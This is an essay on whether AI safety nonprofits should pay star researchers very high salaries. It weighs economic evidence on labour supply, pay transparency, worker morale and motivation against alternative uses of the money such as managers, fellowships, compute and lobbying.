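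AI research has more social value than trading. Consumers benefit when competition gives them better or cheaper models, and companies usually keep only a small part of what their inventions are worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that share at about 2% for American businesses between 1948 and 2001. If a star researcher's work wouldn't have existed otherwise, the public could gain many times what the lab does.

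A researcher's move can also spread useful knowledge. When Zhou left Alibaba, the company lost his future work and its exclusive hold on what he knew, but the colleagues who stayed still knew how to train its models. Wallstreetcn compares this to a chef who takes a recipe to another restaurant. No restaurant stays ahead for long, but the city ends up with more good ones. Unlike in the two-lab example, total research increases even though one lab loses.

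But a move can also destroy value without the new employer or the researcher bearing the loss. Research depends on teams that work together for a long time, according to Axios, and departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay. Character.AI survived for a while after Google hired its founders, then filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, according to 宁明亮Seerning. When a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology instead of buying the firm, investors usually get paid before ordinary employees, whose options may be worth nothing.

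The $199 million is a transfer between a company's owners and its researchers, and it makes society as a whole neither richer nor poorer. A charity can't view its own spending that way, because any overpayment leaves less for its beneficiaries. Frontier labs' pay is therefore a poor guide to what a charity should offer. It also includes the value of beating competitors, which doesn't benefit the public.

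### When people disagree about whether progress is good

So far, we have assumed that the social value of research is positive or zero. Many people who worry about transformative AI think that faster progress is harmful because it leaves less time to make the technology safe. They would think that some of the most productive hires make society worse off.

Suppose a star researcher would bring transformative AI forward by four weeks at a frontier lab, and the runner-up would bring it forward by three. People who agree on those estimates could still disagree about the value of hiring the star instead. Someone who thinks each week sooner is worth $1 billion, in diseases cured and goods made cheaper, would value that choice at $1 billion, while someone who thinks each week of extra preparation is worth $1 billion would count it as a $1 billion loss.

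The optimist and the pessimist would also disagree about a charity that hires the star away from the lab to work on safety. The pessimist would count both the safety work and the lab's one-week delay as benefits, while the optimist would subtract $1 billion from the value of the safety work because of the delay. The delay is only a week because the lab would hire the runner-up, and it could be shorter if the lab also raised pay and recruited more people. A charity that counts such delays as a reason to pay more should estimate them as carefully as it estimates the value of the research.

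### The drain from universities

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier's February 2026 article in *Nature* is mainly about a different effect of high pay, the loss of researchers from universities. Academic scientists can follow their curiosity without expecting a profit, and they can criticise AI companies without risking their jobs. They also train the next generation, and doctoral students in Germany did worse after the Nazi government dismissed their professors. A company that hires a professor today doesn't compensate students for the effect on them.

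Sanders and Schneier cite a 2025 study in *AI & Society* by Jurowetzki and three colleagues, who used data from nearly seven million papers to model which researchers move from universities to industry. According to the model, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than researchers with average citations who were ten years into their careers.

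The hundredfold figure compares two probabilities and doesn't show how many people leave universities for industry. If the older researchers had a 1 in 2,000 chance of moving in a given year, for example, the young stars would have a 1 in 20 chance. The two groups also differ in both age and citations. Younger people switch jobs more often in most professions, so part of the gap would exist even if companies didn't care about citations. The ratio also can't separate the effect of pay from that of computing power, which universities lack too. But it does suggest that companies are recruiting the people who would otherwise run university laboratories for the next 30 years.

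Sanders and Schneier argue that money is better spent on strong institutions than on star individuals. An institution can outlast any one person's career and make everyone in it more productive. It also spreads power, because committees decide who gets resources and other scientists review the results. Their examples include the LIGO collaboration, which first detected gravitational waves; the Broad Institute, a centre for genetics research; and Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins.

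John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and 13 of the 29 people who wrote the main AlphaFold paper have now left, according to Nolan. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the summer of 2026 it hired only about two. The AlphaFold team's success supports Sanders and Schneier's view that important science is collective, but the departures suggest that even an excellent institution with Google's money has trouble keeping people when rivals bid for them.

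Sanders and Schneier propose that universities and other public-spirited laboratories do three things instead of joining the bidding:

- They should choose projects that serve the public and don't require beating the frontier labs. In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model whose code, training data and methods are all open. It aims to be trustworthy enough for businesses and public offices, and its makers spent no effort on pursuing superintelligence.
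- They should support researchers at every level and spread pay more evenly, by raising the pay of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and limiting raises for famous professors.
- They should offer rewards that companies can't, such as intellectual freedom, protection from political pressure, and promotion for people who advise governments or maintain free software.

Under the second proposal, a university could give 100 doctoral students $10,000 more each instead of raising one professor's salary by $1 million. Whether that produces better science depends on whether the students' work can replace the professor's, and on how many of them came to the university because of the professor.

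The evidence gives the third proposal modest support. Sanders and Schneier cite research showing that scientists accept salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs that let them publish than for similar jobs that don't. DeepMind's recent history is consistent with this. Its losses grew as it tightened its rules on publishing, though other things changed at the same time. But the best-paid 1% of publishing AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, and 20% less would still be $1.55 million, four times what their counterparts in universities earned.

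### What happens to an employer that refuses to bid

The best reply to Sanders and Schneier is that an employer that refuses to bid may lose the researcher. One university can't lower the market price of AI researchers by paying its professors less. If it limits their raises, some will go to other universities and some to companies, and the pay gap that Sanders and Schneier dislike will remain. When Meta offered Pang more than $200 million, Apple declined to counter, and Pang left.

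High pay doesn't always keep a researcher either. Meta hired Pang away from Apple, then lost him to OpenAI seven months later. Apple was right to let him go if it thought he was worth less to it than $200 million.

For a charity, the reply is strongest when the candidate has no close substitute and would otherwise do work that the charity considers harmful. Suppose hiring a star instead of the runner-up would do as much good as spending $3 million on the charity's other work, but would cost $5 million more. The charity should hire the runner-up. But if it also believes that the star would do $4 million more harm at a frontier lab than the lab's next choice would, hiring the star is worth $7 million, which justifies the higher salary. That conclusion depends heavily on the $4 million figure, which is much harder to estimate than the quality of someone's research. Many of the charity's own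 supporters might also think the star's work at the lab would be beneficial.

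## Whether more money brings in the right people

A charity that decides a researcher is worth $7 million still has to persuade that person to join. The third premise of the argument for very high pay is that money will do this. But the researchers the charity most wants may not care much about money, and high pay may instead attract people it doesn't want.

### Millions for mathematicians

Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggested hiring the most gifted people in any field to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Someone like the mathematician Terence Tao would be offered $5 million for a year, which is $2,500 an hour for 2,000 hours of work. Contracts could be as short as three months, and pay could go as high as $1 billion. The offer would be by invitation only, and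 might go to every winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, or to anyone whom a panel of leading alignment researchers would choose for a dream team.

Colbourn imagined a prestigious fellowship that would start with a two-week retreat, where fellows could bring their families. Those who got interested would stay on, and their pay wouldn't depend on results. If a university objected to losing its star, the funder could pay the university too, for instance $5 million to the University of California, Los Angeles, on top of $10 million to Tao. Colbourn accepted that few such people want a more expensive life, but thought they might want money for scholarships, prizes or an institute of their own.

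Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already looked into the idea. P., a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes his reply that he would "absolutely pay" Tao "if he showed up". But all the advisers Yudkowsky had asked said that nobody can pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that this didn't particularly work for university professors either. A participant in another online discussion reported that people had offered leading computer science academics more than $500,000 a year. The academics frequently refused, the participant said, and some reacted badly, perhaps because the offer felt like a bribe.

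This is weak evidence that higher pay doesn't attract the right people. The same participant said that only a few people had received such offers. Computer scientists who turn down $500,000 may have better offers from Google, in which case their refusal shows only that they want more than $500,000. Yudkowsky was passing on advisers' expectations about Tao, and it isn't clear that anyone had asked Tao himself.

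In 2022 P. drafted an email to Tao and invited other forum users to talk P. out of sending it. Several argued that Tao probably ignored strangers who told him what to work on, and that every clumsy approach would make the next one less welcome. P. held off after hearing that someone with a better chance would contact Tao. Colbourn asked many people and organisations to take on the fellowship and found nobody willing. By March 2023 Colbourn thought it was too late for the plan to be the best option and wanted a worldwide halt to the development of human-level AI instead.

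Mathematicians do sometimes move to employers that pay more. Someone who replied to P. gave the example of Abhinav Kumar, who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. The Chinese technology company Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists, but according to Colbourn, all four kept working on subjects very close to their earlier research. An AI safety charity would need mathematicians to change their subject as well as their employer.

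### What changed two researchers' minds

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, comes closest to a test case. Readers of his blog asked him what it would take to get him to work on alignment. According to one of P.'s respondents, he said he might do it for a year for $500,000. But in *OpenAI!*, Aaronson recalls telling his readers that it wasn't mostly about money, and that he would need a technical question that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked whether he was serious. In June 2022 Aaronson took a year's leave, later extended to two, to work for OpenAI, mostly from home, while spending 30% of his time on his university work.

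His case gives some support to Yudkowsky's advisers, since interest mattered more to him than pay. Yet when he announced the move, he had a few possible projects but hadn't settled on a question. A serious offer, followed by long conversations with people in the field, was enough to get him interested, so a charity shouldn't assume that someone uninterested today will stay that way.

Timing mattered too. Aaronson had known about the worries over AI since about 2005 but thought anything he did would probably be useless or counterproductive. He changed his mind largely because of GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's systems for producing text and images. If a charity had offered him $5 million in 2010, he might have spent a year on work he didn't believe in.

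In May 2024 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited Aaronson, resigned, and OpenAI split up their team. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson says he would spend his last months there trying to get the company to use watermarking, which marks AI-written text so that others can detect it. He planned to return to academia but to redirect some of his research to AI safety and recruit students to work on it. This is a good argument for short fellowships, even expensive ones. If two years' pay changes what someone works on for the next twenty, each year of work costs a tenth of what it first appears to. But GPT-3 might have changed the direction of Aaronson's research even without OpenAI's money.

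In *Scott Aaronson is joining OpenAI to work on AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant suspected that the largest benefit of paying Aaronson would be convincing other researchers, funders and politicians that the problem was real. If so, a very high salary could undo that benefit. Colleagues who see a respected scientist change fields for ordinary pay may conclude that the new field is important, but if they hear that the scientist got $5 million, they can more simply explain the move by the money.

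By 2026 at least one Fields medallist had made the move that Colbourn wanted to pay for. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the medal in July and announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). He called AI safety the most important question of our time and said that an AI lab was the best place for him to work on it. In September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. The institute, in the San Francisco Bay Area, is independent of any company or university and plans its first full research semester for January 2027 (Be Giant, *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*).

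Tsimerman had been worried about AI for years, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways it could kill most or all of humanity, so OpenAI didn't need money to interest him in the subject. Ken Ono, a mathematician who left the University of Virginia for the startup Axiom Math, says his new salary is similar to his old one, according to Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it*. He also has shares in Axiom, which investors valued at $1.6 billion in 2026. A charity could match his salary but couldn't offer him shares, which may make his total pay much higher.

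Tao now takes the subject seriously. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president that the speed of AI development was very worrying. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced the letter on Tao's blog. Tao added a note saying that he supported it but couldn't sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry. Advice from several years ago that people like Tao aren't interested is therefore out of date, although supporting a letter is much easier than giving up mathematics for a year. A charity could ask such people what they would accept. Colbourn suggested starting with a survey, which would cost almost nothing.

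### Telling who is worth the money

A charity that can attract plenty of famous people with money still has to know which of them can do the work. In *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a buyer who can't judge expertise can't reliably purchase it. For example, Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year that an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his family from the disease by deliberately infecting them with cowpox, a milder illness. The king could have paid any price for Jesty's method, but he had no way to tell Jesty from the many people who would have sold him useless cures.

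Yudkowsky made a similar objection to hiring "legible geniuses", people whose achievements outsiders can easily recognise. Mathematicians can usually find out whether a proof is right. People who do brilliant work with that kind of feedback may do much worse without it, and he argued that in alignment neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad. The machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni made the point more lightly when Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI, comparing it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager".

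Colbourn proposed letting the best alignment researchers choose the fellows. This helps a charity whose staff can't judge candidates, but only if the experts agree, and in 2022 they disagreed about the basics. Yudkowsky thought alignment research had basically no promising directions, while Aaronson was increasingly optimistic, partly because of the mathematical foundations laid by his former student Paul Christiano. A panel that included both Yudkowsky and Christiano might have struggled to agree on whom to choose. Colbourn also conceded that fellows might produce clever but irrelevant research that others would feel obliged to read.

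Higher pay can make a good hire less likely when anyone can apply. Suppose 100 people apply for a research job at a charity, and ten of them could do it well. The charity judges each applicant correctly 80% of the time, so it approves eight of the ten good applicants and 18 of the 90 others. If it picks one of those 26 at random, it has a 31% chance of getting a good researcher. Now suppose it raises the salary and 200 more people apply, of whom ten are good. The charity now approves 16 good applicants and 56 others, so its chance of hiring a good one falls to 22%, even though twice as many good researchers applied.

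If the charity judged applicants perfectly, it would lose only the time needed to assess them by attracting more. So a charity that is bad at judging applicants may gain more from spending money on trial projects and expert reviewers than on salaries. Making the offer by invitation only also avoids a large number of applications, but the charity then depends on having invited the right people.

A prize for solving alignment avoids the need to judge researchers in advance, but someone still has to judge the claimed solutions, which requires much the same expertise as choosing whom to hire. One of P.'s respondents described a plan to promise $100 million to whoever solves alignment, while paying 100 leading mathematicians and machine-learning researchers $1 million each to try for a year. Prizes work well for famous conjectures because experts can check a proof, but there is no agreed test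 for whether alignment has been solved. When a reader asked Aaronson how hard it was to align one agent with another, he replied that most of the difficulty lay in defining what that meant.

### How many more people would come

For most charities, which aren't trying to hire someone like Terence Tao, the question is whether offering, say, $300,000 instead of $150,000 would bring in better staff. Economists call this effect the labour supply response, meaning how many more people, or better ones, take a job when its pay rises.

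Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours guessed that doubling salaries would enlarge the pool of talent available to effective altruist organisations by about 10%. If he is right, higher pay is a very expensive way to recruit. If a 10% larger pool let a charity with 20 employees on $150,000 each hire 10% more people, doubling salaries would give it 22 employees on $300,000 and raise its annual salary bill from $3 million to $6.6 million. The two extra people would cost $1.8 million each per year, or 12 times the old salary, because the other 20 would get raises too.

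If doubling pay increases the number of staff by a fraction g, each extra person costs 2 + 1/g times the old salary.

| Extra staff when pay doubles | Cost of each extra person | At an old salary of $150,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (Todd's guess) | 12 times the old salary | $1.8 million |
| 50% | 4 times | $600,000 |
| 100% | 3 times | $450,000 |
| 300% | 2.3 times | $350,000 |

A charity might instead keep the same number of jobs and raise pay to attract better candidates. Suppose it has one senior vacancy and 100 suitable candidates, and doubling the salary brings in ten more who are about as good on average. The chance that the best candidate is one of those ten is 1 in 11. In the 2024 survey by Rethink Priorities, leaders valued getting their first choice for a senior job, rather than their second, at about $455,000 on average. A 1 in 11 chance of that is worth about $41,000, but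 doubling a $150,000 salary for three years costs an extra $450,000. Even if the best candidate were certain to be one of the ten, the charity would only just break even. Doubling the salary makes sense only if it attracts someone much further ahead of the other candidates than a typical first choice is.

Some people have argued for higher pay and asked what a charity gains by paying less than the market. Todd's guess could easily be too low, because charities know who applied but know little about who decided not to apply after seeing the salary. People with the best outside offers are the most likely to be put off, so those whom higher pay would attract might be better than average.

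*Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, found a much stronger response to pay in an experiment in Mexico. A government recruitment drive there advertised different salaries in different places, chosen at random. The paper estimated that a 1% rise in pay increased the supply of workers by about 2%, whereas Todd's guess implies an increase of about 0.14%. If the paper's estimate held over a large range, doubling pay would quadruple the supply.

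The Mexican jobs were ordinary public posts in poor areas, and many people could do them. Very few people can do original AI safety research, and some of them earn $1 million or more a year. Their interest in a job probably doesn't rise steadily with pay. A researcher who would leave a frontier lab for no less than $500,000 would turn down both $150,000 and $300,000. An employer that tried both offers would see no response and might wrongly conclude that the researcher didn't care about money. So Todd could be right about what happens when a charity doubles its salaries and still be wrong about what would happen if it quadrupled them for a few people.

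### Does low pay select for commitment?

Charities also worry that high pay would attract people who don't share their aims. *The Dangers of High Salaries Within EA Organisations* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that someone who takes a large pay cut to join a charity probably believes in its work, whereas someone who joins for a large salary may steer it in a worse direction or leave when a rival offers more. Colbourn similarly worried that rich fellows might come to want more money and go on to build more powerful AI instead of safer AI.

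Economists have modelled part of this. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak consider workers who care about what their employer is trying to achieve. In a simple version, a project succeeds with probability e, where e is the worker's effort, and effort costs the worker e²/2. The worker gets a bonus b if the project succeeds, and also values its success at θ ("theta"), for reasons that have nothing to do with pay. The worker then chooses

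e = b + θ.

If θ, which measures how much a worker cares about the mission, is 0.3, a bonus of 0.2 produces effort of 0.5. A worker who doesn't care about the mission needs a bonus of 0.5 to work as hard. A charity whose staff believe in its work can therefore rely less on bonuses.

This explains why committed people may need less money to work hard. But low pay won't necessarily attract them, because people also choose jobs by what they could earn elsewhere. In the next table, each candidate's reservation wage is their best other offer minus the pay they would give up for the charity's mission.

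| Candidate | Best other offer | Pay they would give up for the mission | Reservation wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brilliant and committed | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Brilliant, not committed | $1,000,000 | nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Ordinary and committed | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Ordinary, not committed | $200,000 | nothing | $200,000 |

If the charity pays $150,000, it can hire only the committed candidate of ordinary ability, so low pay selects for commitment but keeps out talent. At $200,000 it also attracts the ordinary candidate who doesn't care about the mission, but not the brilliant one who would give up half a million dollars a year to work there. At $500,000 that candidate joins too, while the brilliant one who doesn't care still stays away. Accepting a salary shows commitment only if the person could earn more elsewhere, so a charity that pays everyone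 the same low salary mostly selects people without better offers.

Stefan Schubert, a philosopher and psychologist who studies effective altruism, objected that willingness to accept low pay is a poor sign of the qualities a charity wants, because generous people don't necessarily care about doing good effectively. Lucius Caviola, Schubert and colleagues measured both traits in *What psychological traits predict interest in effective altruism?* (2022) and found only a weak correlation between them. If the traits were uncorrelated, only a tenth of the most generous 10% of people would also be in the top 10% for concern with effectiveness. A weak correlation makes that share somewhat larger, but most people who passed a test of generosity would still fall short on the other trait. This matters a great deal for an AI safety charity, because a generous researcher who picks the wrong problem does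 little good.

Two field experiments had different results on whether higher pay attracts less public-spirited people. In the Mexican study, the higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and were no less motivated to serve the public. In Uganda, Erika Deserranno gave people different information about likely earnings in a new job promoting health in their villages. Her *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) reports that the prospect of higher earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged the most public-spirited, who would have performed better and stayed longer. People took the higher earnings as a sign that the job did less for the community.

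The Ugandan job was new, so applicants used the pay to guess what it was like. This is less of a risk for a well-known charity, because candidates can find out what it does. A new AI safety group that advertised $2 million salaries might have the same problem as the Ugandan employer, since candidates could mistake it for another AI company.

Charities can also offer things other than pay. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern examined job offers to biologists who had recently finished their doctorates. He compared different offers to the same person because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, so comparing different scientists can hide how much pay they would give up for freedom. Employers that let scientists publish and pursue their own research offered salaries around a fifth lower, which fits Sanders and Schneier's figure.

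Aaronson seems to value that freedom highly. In May 2024, with a few months left at OpenAI, he wrote that he never wanted to have to censor what he said about the main problems he was working on. A charity that lets its researchers publish and speak freely can expect to pay less than a secretive company. But a discount of a fifth would close only a small part of the gap between a charity's pay and a frontier lab's, so the charity has to rely on its mission to make up the rest, or pay more.

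Job security might matter more to younger people than high pay. One participant in the discussions about Tao came to think that alignment would gain more from hiring many doctoral students, promising most of them research posts for three to five years, and then giving most of that group permanent jobs. The participant argued that mathematicians who care a lot about money can go into finance, that those who stay in academia badly want a permanent position before they are 35, and that French mathematics has remained strong despite low pay. A charity that depends on yearly donations would struggle to keep such a promise, but a university could make it if the same donors gave it an endowment.

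### Pay rules in use

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, said in 2021 that it would pay about 30% less than people could earn in industry, with salaries starting at around $150,000. This is close to the kind of test the table suggests, because the sacrifice rises with the outside offer. Someone who could earn $200,000 would give up $60,000, and someone who could earn $1 million would give up $300,000. But the rule would be absurd for superstars. Epoch AI's $30 million researcher would still get $21 million a year, far more than most charities could pay even if the researcher were worth it.

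METR has advertised salaries of $286,000 to $503,000, and in some listings it is open to paying more for exceptional people. A postdoctoral researcher on $50,000 would earn nearly six times as much at the bottom of that range, while a researcher on $1 million at a frontier lab would take a pay cut of about half even at the top. METR can therefore use its pay to test the commitment of people leaving frontier labs, but it has to rely on interviews and trial work for people leaving universities.

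In August 2026 Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said that it was short of people, not funds. A surplus at METR doesn't justify every salary it could afford, because donors can give to other groups instead.

Barnes's statement also does not explain why METR is short of people. If strong candidates are turning it down for frontier labs, higher offers could help. But there may be very few people who can do the work, and most of them may already have jobs that METR would not want them to leave. METR may also lack the senior staff to train newcomers, in which case a higher salary would attract people whom nobody has time to supervise.

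METR could find out which explanation is right from its own hiring records. If it made offers to 20 people and 12 went to frontier labs for twice the money, it should try offering some candidates more. If 18 of the 20 accepted and METR had struggled to find 20 people good enough to hire, raising pay would mostly give more money to people who were coming anyway. Even then, a few excellent researchers might not have applied because of the salary range. METR could test that by asking five excellent researchers who hadn't applied what they would need to join.

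## What else a nonprofit could do with the money

Suppose one of those five researchers would join for $5 million a year. Before agreeing, the charity would have to work out the full cost of the hire, which could be far more than $5 million, and the opportunity cost, meaning the good that the same money would do in its best other use.

### The raises that one salary sets off

A charity with 35 employees who earn $400,000 on average has a payroll of $14 million. Hiring one more person at $5 million raises that by 36%. If ten colleagues who do similar work then ask for more, and the charity raises their pay from $400,000 to $1 million each, it spends another $6 million a year. The hire then costs $11 million a year in total, or 79% of the old payroll.

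In general,

cost of one more hire = w + n × Δw,

where w is the newcomer's pay, n is the number of colleagues who get raises and Δw is the average raise. Economics textbooks use this formula for an employer that has to pay everyone the same and can only attract more people by paying more. If the charity has to go from $400,000 to $410,000 to find its 36th employee, it pays the newcomer $410,000 and the other 35 an extra $350,000, so one more person costs $760,000.

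These raises reduce what the charity can afford to offer a star. Suppose the researcher is worth at most $5 million a year to it, and each of the ten colleagues will insist on a raise equal to a tenth of the gap between the newcomer's pay and their own $400,000. Paying the researcher a salary of w then costs the charity w + 10 × 0.1 × (w − $400,000), or 2w − $400,000. This total reaches $5 million when w is $2.7 million, so that is the most the charity should offer.

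Raises are also hard to take back. If the star leaves after a year and the ten colleagues stay for three years on $1 million a year each, the charity will have spent an extra $23 million and got one year of the star's work. Some of that money may still do good by keeping colleagues who would have left. A signing bonus, which apparently made up much of Sutskever's pay in 2016, probably sets less of a precedent than a permanent salary.

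An employer that fears setting off raises may turn away people worth hiring. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) models how this happens. In a simple version, every worker is worth $1 million a year to the employer, and the lowest pay they would accept varies evenly from nothing to $1 million. If pay is secret, the employer gains from hiring anyone who asks for less than $1 million. If workers can see each other's pay and all demand the highest rate, the employer has to choose one rate for everyone. At a rate of w million dollars, it attracts a share w of the workers and gains 1 − w million dollars on each. Its total gain is proportional to w(1 − w), which is largest when w is 0.5. The employer therefore pays everyone it hires $500,000 and refuses someone who wants $600,000, even though that person's work is worth $1 million.

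When US states passed laws protecting workers' right to discuss their pay, wages fell by about 2%, as the model predicts. They fell least where individual workers already had little bargaining power. *Is Pay Transparency Good?* (Cullen, 2023) reviewed studies of such policies in five countries and concluded that letting colleagues see each other's pay narrows the pay gaps between them but lowers average wages.

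A charity can't easily keep its highest salaries secret, because Form 990 lists them, and colleagues who see a very high salary may ask for raises. The charity may therefore be sensible to refuse to pay one researcher $5 million, even if the researcher is worth that much. But in the model, all workers are equally valuable. Colleagues have a weaker claim to a raise if the newcomer is plainly better than they are.

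### What colleagues do when they find out

If the charity doesn't give its other staff raises, some of them may leave or work less. The best-known test of how people react to colleagues' pay took place at the University of California. In March 2008 the Sacramento Bee newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees in a searchable online database. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, took 41,975 names from the staff directories of three campuses and emailed a random selection of them about the database. A few days later they surveyed everyone on the list and analysed 6,411 of the replies.

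The email raised the share of people who had used the database from 19% to almost 50%. Staff who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became a tenth of a standard deviation less satisfied. The share of them who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about 20%. Those who earned more than the median did not become more satisfied.

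These figures understate the effect of seeing colleagues' pay, because many people who got the email never looked. If the email affected only the extra 28% who looked because of it, it made them about 15 percentage points more likely to plan a job search. The effect on staff in general is probably no larger, since the people who care most about relative pay were also the most likely to look. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and people who plan to look for a job may not leave, although Card and colleagues found some signs that more of the lowest-paid did leave.

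A person's pay rank in the department mattered more than the size of the pay gap. This is mildly encouraging for a charity considering one enormous salary, because a newcomer at the top lowers everyone else's rank by only one place, whether the salary is $1 million or $5 million. But employees in the study earned around $67,000 on average, and presumably few of them worked beside someone who earned 12 times as much for a similar job.

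People also tolerate a pay gap better when they can see a reason for it. In a month-long experiment with factory workers in India, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (*The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, 2018) paid everyone in some teams the same daily wage and paid members of other teams according to their initial productivity. When workers couldn't easily tell who produced more, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. When the differences in productivity were obvious, unequal pay had no discernible effect.

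A Fields Medal gives colleagues an obvious reason for a high salary, but they find it much harder to see good judgement about which experiments to run. That judgement is the advantage AI agents seem least likely to erase soon.

Unequal pay can also make people work harder. In the 1990s the American windscreen company Safelite switched from paying its fitters by the hour to paying them for each windscreen they installed. The economist Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and the rest came largely from Safelite attracting and keeping faster fitters.

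Seeing what more senior people earn can have a similar effect. Cullen describes a study of a large bank in which employees who learned that their peers earned more than they had thought worked fewer hours and sold less. But in workplaces that reward merit, learning what people in higher positions earn has made employees work harder, because they expected a promotion to bring higher pay.

This is a much better reason for a steep pay scale that staff can climb than for a single $5 million post, which hardly any of them could hope to reach. Managers also can't count insights the way Safelite counted windscreens.

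### What $5 million would buy

The table shows roughly what a nonprofit could buy instead of paying a $5 million salary. The price of a fellowship place is an assumption, and the price of an experiment is the average cost of one attempt by the best model in TasteVal.

| Use of $5 million a year | How much it buys | What may run short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers at $400,000 each | 12 | Senior people to supervise them |
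| Fellowship places at $50,000 each | 100 | Mentors, and jobs afterwards |
| Research managers at $500,000 each | 10 | Experienced candidates |
| Research attempts by AI at $282 each | about 17,700 | People to choose problems and check results |
| Lobbying the US government | 16 times what the largest AI safety lobbying group spent in 2025 | Good lobbyists |

Fellowships that train people for AI safety research already produce far more newcomers than the field can easily absorb. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete such programmes that year. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the most prestigious, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, though weaker programmes probably have less success. There aren't enough experienced researchers to supervise so many beginners, so employers look for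 people who can work independently from the start. Funding another 100 places would mostly add to the number of people looking for jobs in the field.

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), a forum user called Nick asked why organisations with money and hundreds of strong applicants pay a few senior people so much instead of hiring more. His example was Yudkowsky, who reportedly earns $600,000. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills or background a job needs, and that organisations may not have the management capacity for more staff. Nick answered that they should then spend money on managers and training.

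Nick's answer is persuasive if good managers are available. Suppose a manager can supervise six junior researchers, each of whom earns $200,000 and does work worth $400,000 to the charity. Without a manager, the charity can't use any of them. Together the six produce $1.2 million more than they cost, so the charity could pay a manager up to that much and at least break even. If managers cost only $400,000, three such teams would cost $4.8 million, slightly less than the star, and the charity would have 18 more researchers.

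The argument for very high pay can therefore apply to a good manager who has never had a brilliant research idea. Higher pay may also attract more managers than original researchers, because many people in other industries know how to manage. But charities usually want managers who also understand AI safety, which leaves far fewer candidates. Alex Parry, another participant in the discussion, thought that charities made the shortage worse by preferring candidates with a couple of years in the effective altruism movement to those with much longer experience elsewhere.

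If the charity can find only one good manager, it can spend only $1.6 million on such a team, and the other $3.4 million has to go to something less useful. A star researcher who looks expensive compared with the first team may be a reasonable hire once the charity can't find another good manager.

Grantmakers are scarce too, though arguments about star salaries rarely mention them. Only 30 to 60 people in the world assess AI safety grants, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tripled its technical AI safety team over about a year. The team's grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and it judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. It had three grant investigators in late 2025, so each handled roughly $47 million. An investigator who made their share of the grants 5% more effective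 would add more than $2 million of value a year.

Computing is the easiest thing on the list to buy because it doesn't require a supervisor or a contract. It helps a charity whose researchers have good ideas waiting to be tested, until they have more results than they can check.

### Is research better funded than lobbying?

Some writers on AI safety funding urge donors to stop giving to research charities and fund lobbying instead, because they say the charities already have plenty of money. They point out that the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the US government in 2025, while the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000. They also argue that companies can ignore a new safety method unless the law makes them use it.

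US law partly explains the imbalance. Charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying and can't support candidates for office. Another type of nonprofit, the 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit, but donors can't deduct gifts to it from their taxable income, and private foundations tend to avoid it. Consider a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity and saves about $341,000 in federal tax. For the same personal cost, the donor could give a lobbying group about $659,000. The lobbying group therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar to be the better choice. (The sum changes if the donor gives shares.)

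The spending gap is a weak argument on its own, because the case for a donation depends on how much the next dollar would achieve. A lobbying group can be as short of good lobbyists as a research charity is of managers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, recommended a lobbying group called the AI Policy Network in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, a forum discussion from October 2025, despite believing that the group already had funding for most of 2026. Stein-Perlman thought some gifts to politicians and campaign groups could do five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups.

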